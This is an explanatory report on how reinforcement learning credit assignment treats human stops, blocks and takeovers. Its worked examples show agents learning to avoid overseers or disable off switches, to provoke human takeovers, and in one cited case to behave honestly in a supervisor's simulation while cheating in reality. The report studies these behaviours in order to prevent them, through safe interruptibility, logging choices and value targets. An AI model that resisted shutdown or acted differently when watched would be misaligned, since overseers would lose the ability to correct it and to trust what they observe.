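# How credit assignment determines what a reinforcement learning agent learns from human interventions

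## What credit assignment is and how a human intervention enters it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Rewards often arrive long after the decisions that earned them. For example, a chess program may lose at move sixty because of a mistake at move twelve. Credit assignment is the part of training that determines how much credit or blame each earlier decision gets for a late result.

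Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, observing that each eventual success is "associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) compared six later restatements of it and found broad agreement on the informal idea but very little on how to define credit mathematically. Most practical algorithms estimate what happens, on average, after an action and use that average as a stand-in for the action's credit. The average reflects everything that follows the action, including luck and other people's decisions.

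A human overseer may respond to a robot's actions by stopping it, blocking a particular move, or taking the controls. The intervention changes how the episode ends, and the algorithm passes the changed result back to earlier steps by the same rule it uses for any other result. The agent may learn what the overseer intended, learn nothing, or learn that certain places and actions prompt an intervention and start to avoid or seek them.

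Developers increasingly have to build for such interventions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent at any point, through mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning loop. Such a mechanism can ensure that the stop works, but it does not determine how a training run will later use the record of the stop.

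### The quantities a learning algorithm works with

At each time step t the agent finds itself in a state s, which describes its situation, and chooses an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

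Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and as 8.1 when it is two steps away.

The action value is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The state value V(s) is the same expectation, except that the policy chooses the first action. An agent that acts on these values usually takes the action with the highest Q. Other agents don't rank actions by Q, but give some actions a higher probability than others. In both cases, the trained agent's learned preference is the order in which it ranks its available actions, and this report is about how an intervention changes that order.

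The agent has to estimate these values from experience. It could wait for the end of each episode and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning works sooner, after a single step, by comparing the old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the difference, the temporal-difference error, as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first part, r + γV(s′), is the target. The algorithm moves V(s) towards it by a fraction set by the learning rate. Since V(s′) is itself an estimate, the algorithm is using one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping. Its advantage is that the agent can learn from incomplete sequences of experience (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Bootstrapping also spreads a change in one state's value, update by update, to the states that lead there. A human who intervenes at one point in an episode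 can therefore change values at points where no human intervened.

One more distinction concerns whose behaviour the values describe. On-policy methods learn the value of the behaviour that the agent actually follows, exploratory moves and all. The standard example is Sarsa, whose target for Q(s, a) is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that really came next. Off-policy methods learn about a different policy from the one that produced the data. Q-learning, the best known of them, uses

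r + γ max Q(s′, b)

with the maximum over all actions b open to the agent in s′. For an agent left to itself the difference mostly concerns exploration. Once a human can replace a′, it becomes a difference in whether the human's choice enters the target at all.

### Stops, blocks and corrections

An intervention is any act by which an overseer changes what the agent does. One kind is a stop, in which the overseer halts the agent temporarily or until the episode ends. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small test world for this case, in which an agent crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor. The agent often has to be switched off there so that it does not run into the people working in the warehouse.

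A block is narrower, in that the overseer prevents one proposed action, and a safe default may take its place. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues built a training scheme around blocks. As *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) describes it, the human blocks an action that could lead to a failure and supplies another, and the agent receives a negative reward.

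In a correction, the overseer takes over from the agent for one or more steps, as a driving instructor does with dual controls. Terms vary between papers. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reserves "intervention" for the moment the human takes control and calls the driving that follows a "demonstration". The distinction is useful because the takeover is evidence that something was going wrong, the driving is evidence of what to do instead, and an algorithm can learn from either one alone.

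All of these acts make the executed action, which the world responds to, differ from the proposed action, which the agent's policy chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalizes this difference by adding a function P(a | π, s) to the usual description of a task. The function gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. It equals π(a | s) in an ordinary task, but under oversight it can be almost any function, including one that depends on what the agent would have done in a different state.

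*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to drones. A navigation policy proposes a turn rate, and a pilot or an automatic collision-avoidance system may substitute another. The drones had more collisions after the policy regained control, because its running memory had filled with observations from manoeuvres it had not chosen. This hazard occurs at the control boundary, the moment when control passes between human and agent, but it arises in flight, after the policy has finished training. This report is about the lasting changes that come from training on interventions.

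Interventions differ in purpose as well as in form. A neutral intervention should not change what the agent learns about its task. For example, an operator might switch a robot off for maintenance or because a colleague is in the way, not because the robot did anything wrong. An instructive intervention should teach the agent that what it was doing was wrong. The penalty in Saunders's scheme makes its blocks instructive. Takeovers are also instructive in a method called RLIF, which, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives the agent a negative reward when a human takeover begins. RLIF is meant to learn from takeovers even when the human is not especially good at controlling the agent, and the fact that the human stepped in is enough for that.

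The data often don't show why a human intervened. A stop for maintenance and a stop made in anger can produce the same sequence of states, actions and rewards, and an algorithm given only that sequence will treat them alike. Whoever sets up the training has to provide the information that distinguishes them.

### How a neutral stop can still teach

An agent can learn from being stopped even if the stop carries no penalty. Orseau and Armstrong showed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1, which is higher because this job matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time the robot goes out, and a human then has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, so it gets 0.

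Suppose each job is done once and there is no discounting. Without the human, an outing is worth 1 and sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot should go out. With the human, an outing is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and sorting is still worth 0.6, so the robot learns to stay in. The human never punished it, and the reward function is the one its designers wanted. The shutdown took away a reward that the robot would otherwise have earned, and the algorithm attributed the loss to the robot's last decision, which was to go outside.

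The robot's conclusion is accurate for a world that includes the human, since it rains half the time, the outing fails half the time, and 0.5 is less than 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong, however, do not count the shutdowns as part of the task. They want the robot to act as though it will never be interrupted again, and so to keep treating the outing as the better job. Which view is right depends on what the owners want. If they want the robot to plan around the rain, the shutdowns provide useful information. Orseau and Armstrong allow for a similar case, in which an agent that is due to be switched off at two every morning ought to prepare for it, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. If the shutdowns are a temporary nuisance and the owners still want their boxes carried in, the robot has mistaken its supervisor's behaviour for a feature of the job.

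### What counts as a leak

A leak is a change in the agent's learned preferences that the overseer did not intend the intervention to cause, so what counts as a leak depends on the overseer's purpose. After a neutral stop, any change in how the agent ranks the options in its task is a leak. After an instructive stop, which is meant to change the agent's preferences, only changes beyond the intended lesson are leaks. If the agent learns nothing from an instructive stop, that is a different kind of failure.

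The form that worries safety researchers most is avoidance of the overseer. In the test world of Leike and colleagues, the agent has a 50% chance of being halted in the corridor, and a button on a longer route disables the off switch. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A halted agent therefore ends on about −100, while an agent that gets through ends on 50 minus the number of steps it took. Pressing the button takes a few extra steps but removes a 50% chance of losing more than 100 points, so an agent that simply maximises this reward does best to press it. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

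Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid an overseer. It can move to situations where interventions are rarer or weaker, by hiding or by disabling a switch, or it can stay where it is and adapt its behaviour to avoid triggering them. In their example of the second, an agent can do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to get one more point. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in a simulation and aborts the real attempt if the simulated agent cheats. One of the training methods they tried, a black-box search for the highest-scoring policy, produced a policy that behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality.

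An agent can also learn to provoke help. If the human takes over and drives well whenever the agent is in trouble, then trouble leads to good outcomes. In the driving experiments of *HAIM-DRL* (2024), an agent trained without any mechanism to limit takeovers tended to head straight for the edge of the road. The human reliably took over there, and the human's good driving raised the agent's value estimates. This is dangerous for a car that will later drive alone. Langlois and Everitt similarly warn that a policy should not come to rely on overrides that exist in training but disappear in deployment.

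Credit assignment can also lower the value of a long series of correct steps because a human halted the agent afterward for an unrelated reason. Long tasks make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews credit assignment for agents built on language models, which may take from ten to more than a hundred turns over a task. Many training methods for these agents give the entire episode a single score, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. A human stop at turn 40 that lowers the score would likewise penalize all the turns before it.

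More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Zhang proves that when a hidden factor affects both the agent's actions and their outcomes, a log of text, actions and outcomes is not always enough to determine even the sign of an action's credit. An overseer's unrecorded reason for intervening could well be such a factor.

These forms overlap in practice. The warehouse robot assigns blame to going outside, which was a sound decision, and as a result it also avoids the human with the off switch. It does this without any representation of the human. A table of numbers and an averaging rule are enough to produce behaviour that might be described as "resisting" shutdown.

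### The corridor example

A smaller example lets us follow a leak number by number. It was invented for this report, though it closely resembles the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues.

The agent starts in state S, where it has two actions. "Short" leads to a corridor, X, and from X the action "forward" leads to the goal and a reward of 10. "Detour" leads to another state, D, and from D "forward" leads to the goal and a reward of 8. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. When the agent proposes "forward" in X, an overseer replaces it with "wait" with probability 1/2. "Wait" ends the episode with a reward of 0. Nobody intervenes in D.

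This intervention is a block because it replaces the agent's proposed action with a default action, but it is simpler to call it a stop because the default ends the episode. The overseer intends the stop to be neutral. For example, someone may have been crossing the corridor, and the agent did nothing wrong by being there.

What is "short" worth? The answer depends on whether the stops count.

| | Value of "short" at S | Value of "detour" at S | Preferred action |
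|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring stops | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | short |
| Counting stops | 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | detour |

If the stops are not meant to affect what the agent learns, it should estimate 9 for the short route and 7.2 for the other, and keep taking the short route however often someone halts it there. If it estimates 4.5 for the short route instead, the stops have leaked into what it learned. It then takes the other route, which the task's own rewards rank lower, and encounters the overseer less often as a result.

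The overseer doesn't have to intervene often for this to happen. If the overseer stops the agent on the short route with probability p, that route is worth 9 × (1 − p), which is less than 7.2 when p exceeds 0.2, or one attempt in five. Below that rate, the value of "short" still drops, but it stays higher than the value of the other action, so the agent's choices don't reveal the change.

The example also shows how an overseer who acts only in X can change the agent's preference in S. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values, 10 for being in X and 9 for choosing "short", before the stops begin. If the algorithm counts the stops, its estimate for X falls towards 5. The next time the agent chooses "short", the target for that choice can be as low as 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate at S starts to fall too.

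If the overseer had stopped the agent to teach it to avoid an unsafe corridor, the switch to "detour" would be the intended result, and an agent that kept its value of 9 would have failed to learn the lesson.

Whether training arrives at 9 or at 4.5 depends on several choices, which come up in roughly the same order in any training run. The first is whether to log the proposed action, the executed action or both. The next choices are the value target, how many real rewards it includes before an estimate replaces the rest, and how many earlier steps a single surprise updates. The discount factor then determines how much a distant stop counts. Methods that compare each action with the policy's average also need a rule for the steps where a human was in control. The last choice is whether to attach a reward or a penalty to the intervention itself.

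## Recording a stop, block or correction in the training data

Before any learning rule runs, most reinforcement learning code stores one record per step, containing the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and a flag for whether the episode ended there. These fields are unambiguous on an ordinary step. When a human intervenes, the action to record could be the one the agent chose or the one that was carried out, and the episode may have ended because the task finished or because the human stopped it. This section assumes that the learner always uses one-step Q-learning, to isolate the effect of what is recorded.

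### The proposed action or the executed one

In the corridor, the overseer replaces "forward" with "wait" half the time. If the log stores the executed action, each record from X shows either "forward" followed by a reward of 10 or "wait" followed by 0. Q-learning keeps a separate value for each action, so "forward" settles at 10 and "wait" at 0. To update "short", the algorithm discounts the larger of these values, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The result would still be 9 if the overseer stepped in on nine attempts out of ten.

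If the log stores the proposed action, every record from X lists "forward", followed by a reward of 10 in half the records and 0 in the rest. The value of "forward" falls to 5 and that of "short" to 4.5, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 7.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first stop lowers the value of "forward" from 10 to 9, and the next target for "short" is 8.1 instead of 9.

Any protection Q-learning gets from being off-policy comes from taking the maximum over the action values in X. That doesn't help here, because the stops have already lowered the value of "forward" itself.

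Langlois and Everitt ran Q-learning on two gridworlds, logging the actions executed rather than the ones the agent chose. One was the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The trained agent left the off switch alone, as its designers would want, but it also drank the whisky. Both results occur because the algorithm ignores any difference between the action the agent chose and the one executed. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the desired behavior in both worlds by logging the chosen action in the whisky world, so that the random moves count as part of the environment. This works only if the replacement depends on what the agent would do in its current state. It fails for the supervisor who judges the agent by a simulated run, since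 a record of one state and one action doesn't include the simulated behavior that caused the replacement.

Logging the wrong action when a human corrects the agent can teach it to provoke help. Suppose the agent in X proposes "turn", which would run it into a wall for a reward of 0, and a human takes over and walks it to the goal. A log of executed actions credits "forward" with 10 and contains nothing about "turn". A log of proposed actions credits "turn" with 10, so the agent learns that turning into the wall is as good as going forward. Such values can make an agent behave like the HAIM-DRL agents, which headed for the edge of the road.

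Logging the executed action works only if the agent's choice is sometimes executed. If the overseer replaces "forward" every time, the log never contains it, and its value stays at its initial setting, often 0. Occasionally trying random actions, the usual remedy, doesn't guarantee coverage when someone else can override them. Orseau and Armstrong solve this in theory by giving the agent some probability of not complying when a human presses the button, and shrinking that probability towards zero as training goes on. In practice, few operators would accept a real robot that sometimes ignores the button.

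Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looks instead for blocking rules that still let the agent try every action in each state by some route. On a small grid, a rule against two right moves in a row blocks "right" in a given cell only if the agent entered that cell by moving right, so it can still try the move after arriving another way. A rule that allows "right" only after two consecutive upward moves always blocks it in the lower two rows, so the agent never learns its value there. Chen's test for whether a rule preserves the best policy requires a known environment with no randomness, which limits it to cases such as when a teacher already has a full model of the task.

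### Blocks by an automatic shield

Automatic blocking raises the same question. A shield is a program that checks the agent's actions against a formal safety rule, using a rough model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it either before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield placed before the choice offers the agent only safe actions, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with MaskablePPO, a version of the PPO algorithm that rules out forbidden actions before the agent picks one.

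A shield placed after the agent's choice replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The agent then updates the safe action with the reward that followed. For the unsafe action it proposed, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a punishment or the same reward as the safe action. Under the same-reward rule, if an agent at a cliff edge proposes to step off and the shield moves it back, the agent credits both actions equally. This does no harm while the shield is running, but without it the agent has no reason to prefer the safe move. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. They also keep it on under the punishment rule, because punishment doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy.

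Penalties also hurt performance in their experiments. In a gridworld with a moving opponent, some agents submitted a ranking of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The agent that submitted rankings and received no penalties found the best path, while agents that received penalties or proposed only one action per step settled on worse paths.

Crediting the proposed action can be sound in theory, because the shield and the environment together form a larger environment that the agent can learn. This requires the shield to choose replacements in the same way over time, but human overseers get tired or come to trust the agent. If the corridor's overseer goes from stopping 30% of attempts to stopping 70%, the value of "short" under proposed-action logging falls from 6.3 to 2.7, even though the task hasn't changed.

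*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents that trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the experimenters either switched it off at once or phased it out gradually. Agents whose shield was phased out performed as well as agents that kept it. One likely reason is that more of the agent's proposed actions reach the environment during the phase-out, so the training data begin to record the effects of those actions. Removing the shield also removes the formal safety guarantee, and only the agents that kept the shield never broke the safety rule.

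### A true ending or a cut

Suppose the overseer halts the agent as it arrives in X, before it proposes anything there. The log contains "short", a reward of 0 and the next state X, and only the flag remains to be set. If the flag marks a true ending, the algorithm counts no reward after X, and the target is 0. The half of the arrivals that the overseer doesn't halt give a target of 9, so the average is 4.5. If the flag marks a truncation, meaning that the recording stopped but the task could have gone on, the algorithm bootstraps from X. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether or not the overseer stepped in.

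Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this distinction for a more mundane interruption. Trainers often reset an agent after a fixed number of steps to give it more varied experience, even though the task itself has no time limit. The correct target is then

- r, if the environment ended the episode;
- r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out.

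According to Pardo and colleagues, it is a common mistake to treat time-outs as environmental endings. The Gym toolkit they used did this by default, so a designer could do it without noticing.

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move cost 1 and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated time-outs as true endings always headed for the nearest goal. An agent that bootstrapped at time-outs learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. In another test, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps later hopped for at least a million. They extend their rule to any early ending that the environment did not cause, and a neutral stop by a human fits that description.

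Their results also apply to experience replay, in which the algorithm stores old records and learns from them repeatedly. How often an agent runs out of time depends on how well it behaves, so old time-outs don't reflect how often the current agent would run out of time. In a gridworld, a large store of records badly hurt learning, but with bootstrapping at time-outs, the size of the store made almost no difference. Records of human stops probably go out of date in the same way, since an overseer is likely to stop an unskilled agent more often than a competent one.

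Bootstrapping requires a sound estimate of the next state's value. If the overseer stops the agent every time it reaches X, the agent never learns what happens after X, and the target is 0.9 times the initial guess at X's value. Starting some episodes in X under conditions that need no stop would fix this. The log must also contain the right next state. If the human carries the robot to its charging dock before the program writes the record, the algorithm will bootstrap from the dock's value.

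The flag and the choice of action interact. Suppose the overseer replaces "forward" with "wait", as in the original example, and the log stores the proposed action but marks the stop as a truncation in X. The value q of "forward" then satisfies

q = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9q

so q is about 9.1 and "short" is worth about 8.2. The agent still takes the short route. What remains of the leak is the cost of a delay, as if each stop had merely made the agent wait a step and try again.

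In the corridor, marking a stop as a true ending discourages the agent from getting stopped because it would lose the reward ahead. But in a task that deducts one point per step, an agent with 20 steps left is better off if the episode ends now, so the same flag would teach it to get itself stopped.

### Learning from an overseer who ends the episode

For an instructive stop, the lost reward can be useful. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, start from cases such as a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. They assume that each action in each state has a hidden cost c to the passenger, and that the costs add up. The probability of a stop at step h is

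ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and b determines how often stops happen when the costs are zero. A passenger may put up with one sharp turn but not with five, so the last action before the stop need not be the main culprit.

Their algorithm estimates the costs from every step, with or without a stop, because a passenger who stays calm also provides evidence. It then multiplies future rewards by the estimated chance of continuing, 1 − ρ, which acts like a discount factor. In the corridor, a 50% chance of continuing turns the 10 at the goal into 5 and makes "short" worth 4.5. A plain true-ending flag gives the same number, but the fitted model can also assign blame to the earlier steps that built up the cost.

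Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this with people by asking five supervisors to end simulated drives in situations of "continual discomfort". They collected 512 terminations, fitted a model to them, and used it to stop agents during training. A standard learner that ignored the terminations earned an average reward of 4.9, and one with a fixed penalty for each stop earned 7.4. The new method earned 8.3, or 11.8 when it also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward. The spread between runs was about 1.5 points, so the score of 8.3 is weak evidence of an improvement over the fixed penalty, but 11.8 is more convincing. Without the adjustable discount, the new method's score fell from 8.3 to 5.9.

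Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are compatible goals, because an agent that keeps going can collect more reward. That works when a passenger stops the car out of fear, but a designer doesn't want the agent to learn to avoid stops unrelated to its driving, such as when a passenger wants to buy a coffee. The model also doesn't distinguish driving more gently from keeping the passenger away from the button, as both would reduce the estimated chance of a stop.

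### Deleting interrupted experience

A simpler idea is to discard every episode that contains an intervention. This works in the corridor because the overseer's decision doesn't depend on what the agent would have found further on. All the remaining trips through X end with 10, so "short" is worth 9.

Stuart Armstrong's counterexample in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* removes that independence. An agent starts in state s₀ with two actions, a and b. Action a leads to s₁, which is worth 1/3 on average, consistent with an even chance of moving to s₃ for a reward of 0 or to s₄ for a reward of 2/3. Action a is therefore worth γ/3. Action b is worth γ/2, so it is better.

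Now a human interrupts the agent whenever it enters s₃, and the trainer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, s₁ always leads to s₄, so the agent estimates the value of s₁ at 2/3 and of action a at 2γ/3. With γ at 0.9, its estimate for a doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while b is still worth 0.45, so the agent switches to a. Because the bad outcomes were deleted, the agent now enters s₃, where the human interrupts it, more often than before. The bias can persist even if the human lets a few visits to s₃ go ahead.

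El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless prove that a form of deletion can work. Their problem involves several agents learning at once, such as two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Although nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, it learns to follow too closely, since that keeps Adam from slowing them both down.

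Logging executed actions does not prevent this if each agent records only its own. In a game that El Mhamdi and colleagues use for their proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. When a human forces the second agent to play 1, the first agent earns less from playing 0, but its log does not contain the cause. One remedy is to log every agent's executed actions. Where that is impractical, El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal to each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and delete the steps where one was.

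This deletion is safe under a condition that Armstrong's example violates. Given the current state and action, the chance of an interruption must not depend on the reward or the next state:

P(interrupted | s, a, r, s′) = P(interrupted | s, a)

The remaining records then contain the same mix of outcomes as they would without interruptions. In Armstrong's example, whether a record of leaving s₁ is kept depends on where the agent ended up. Deleting only the interrupted steps in s₃, and keeping the move that led there, would leave the estimate for s₁ at 1/3, as long as the agent has an accurate value estimate for s₃. El Mhamdi and colleagues also require enough uninterrupted exploration and an update rule, such as Q-learning's, that doesn't depend on the interruptions.

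Human overseers can easily break the independence condition. An overseer who watches the result of a move and then labels it as interrupted is selecting by outcome, even if they meant the label for safety.

Another remedy is to reweight the uninterrupted episodes. An uninterrupted trip through the corridor has a probability of ½ with the overseer and 1 without, so each one counts double and interrupted trips don't count. The average for X is then 10, the correct value. But Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* proves that such estimates can fail to converge if the probability of interruption approaches 1 too quickly. Uninterrupted episodes then become rare and get very large weights, so each new one can change the average sharply. The estimates do converge if the probability of interruption stays below a fixed limit less than 1 and the policy being evaluated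 can reach every state and action.

### Continuing the episode in simulation

A designer can simulate the rest of an interrupted episode instead of deleting it. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a stop button that switches the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation. The human moves the real robot to safety while the learning algorithm keeps receiving simulated observations and rewards. In the corridor, the agent would continue from X to a simulated goal, collect a reward of 10 there, and keep its value of 9 for "short".

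Riedl and Harrison used Q-learning to train an agent in a gridworld for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The agent earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that sent the agent away from the rewarding cell. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

With no interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points per trial, the maximum. When the human used an ordinary button during training, the agent learned to disable it and earned 9,945. With the simulation, the agent left the button alone and again recorded 9,967. But it actually spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, so part of that score was simulated, and an owner who needed work done in the rewarding cell would have got less of it done.

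If the agent is suddenly far from its rewarding cell when it regains control, it loses points on the walk back and may come to associate that loss with the interruption. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent for a while. One drives the real robot with a fixed policy until it reaches a state with the highest reward seen so far. The other keeps learning in the simulation and takes over once the robot is there. When they left out this phase, moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for other cells, the agent always learned to disable the button, but it did not when they restored the phase.

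The main drawback is that the simulator has to match the real sensors and physics. If the corridor's simulator gave a reward of only 5 at the goal, "forward" would average 7.5 and "short" would be worth 6.75, which is less than the detour. If it gave too much reward, stops would become attractive. Riedl and Harrison tested only gridworlds, which are easy to copy exactly, and don't prove that the method always works. Bootstrapping from a truncated episode needs no simulator because it uses the agent's own value estimate for the missing part, but any errors in that estimate carry over.

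### Matching the record to the purpose

When a stop is instructive, every method that preserves the value of 9 prevents the agent from learning from it. The log should therefore keep enough information to support either preserving the value or learning from the stop: the proposed and executed actions, who was in control, the last state before the human moved anything, what ended the episode, and why the human stepped in. A designer can change the treatment later, but cannot recover a proposed action or a reason that was not recorded.

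Recording the reason also allows for mixed cases. Suppose the overseer halts five of ten arrivals in X, two because a person is crossing and three because the agent came in too fast. Treating the first two as truncations and the other three as true endings makes "short" worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Only the three instructive stops lower the value, and the agent takes the detour.

| Logging choice | Value of "short" | What the learner infers | When the choice is right | After an instructive intervention |
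|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 9 | "Forward" always pays 10 | Neutral interventions, if some proposed actions get through | The lesson is lost |
| Proposed action | 4.5 | "Forward" pays 10 half the time | A permanent shield or hazard that the agent should plan around | The lesson survives if interventions are frequent enough; a good correction can reward the mistake |
| Stop as a true ending | 4.5 | Half the arrivals in X lead to nothing | Endings that the task itself causes | The lesson survives if there was future reward to lose |
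| Stop as a truncation | 9 | X is worth 10 whether or not a stop comes | Neutral stops in states with a sound value estimate | The lesson is lost |
| Fitted model of stops | 4.5 | The short route has a 50% chance of a stop | Stops that express the overseer's preferences | The lesson survives and can reach earlier steps |
| Interrupted episodes deleted | 9 here, biased in other tasks | Interrupted attempts never happened | Stops unrelated to how the episode was going or would have gone | The lesson is lost |
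| Interrupted steps deleted | 9 | "Forward" always pays 10 | Signalled interruptions that depend only on the current state and action | The lesson is lost |
| Continuation in simulation | 9 with an exact simulator | Every trip through X reaches the goal | Neutral stops with an accurate simulator | The lesson is lost |

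## Choosing the value target

When Q-learning trains on a log of executed actions, it gives the short route in the corridor its correct value of 9. Sarsa gives the route 4.5 from the same log, so the agent takes the detour. The two rules' targets differ only in the value they assign to the state where the overseer intervenes, and that value determines whether a neutral stop changes the choices that came before it.

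### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. In the training data, it looks as if the agent chose to stop. Their scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has pressed a button or the robot is close to a cliff.
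- The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent complies at time t.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the actions while the interruption lasts. It might back the robot away from the cliff or stop all movement.

An agent with policy π then carries out action a in state s with probability

θₜI(s) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θₜI(s)) · π(a|s)

In the corridor, πᴵᴺᵀ always picks "wait", and θₜI(X) is ½.

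An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions during training, it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To put this in symbols, let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t, interruptions included. Let V*(hₜ) be the value of the best uninterrupted policy from that point on, and Vπ(hₜ) the value of following π from there without interruption. For every initiation function and every interruption policy, there must be a schedule with θₜ rising to 1 under which, with probability 1,

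V*(hₜ) − Vπ(hₜ) → 0

A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. Both versions allow interruptions to distort the agent's choices early in training, as long as the distortion fades.

The definition rules out both seeking and avoiding interruptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) leaves out the ban on seeking them, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

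### A policy that stays away

Planning around interruptions can violate this definition even when it yields the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a also gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0 there.

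Without interruptions, the agent should always take a. It then earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Now suppose that interruptions succeed at least half the time. Always choosing a is then worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

The first term is the reward in s₁, the second is the discounted average reward in s₂, and the last uses a generous reward of 1 for every later step. If the agent stays in s₁ and keeps taking b, it earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The best policy given the interruptions therefore never enters s₂.

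This policy falls 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step, however long training lasts, so it does not meet even the weaker version of the definition. The operator also sees little sign of the problem, because nobody ever has to interrupt an agent that stays in s₁, and its record looks like that of an agent that has behaved well.

### The successor action in three updates

Q-learning, Sarsa and a variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa all move Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards a target. The targets differ only in the action they use for the next state, s′.

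| Rule | Target for Q(s, a) | Action used in s′ | Value of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, b) | The one with the highest value | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The one that was executed, whoever chose it | 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, ã) | A fresh draw from the agent's own policy, executed or not | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

With executed actions in the log, all three rules learn that "forward" in X is worth 10 and "wait" is worth 0. They differ only in how these values affect their estimates for S. Suppose "short" currently has its correct value of 9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the overseer stops the agent on three trips in a row. Q-learning's target is 9 each time, so its estimate stays at 9. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 0 = 0 each time, so its estimate drops from 9 to 8.1, 7.29 and then 6.56. That is less than the 7.2 for "detour", so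 the agent changes its route. From then on it enters the corridor only when it explores, so it rarely gets evidence that might raise the estimate again.

Sarsa's values in X are still correct, so an agent placed there would head for the goal as before. The interruptions affect the decision one step earlier, about whether to go where the overseer is.

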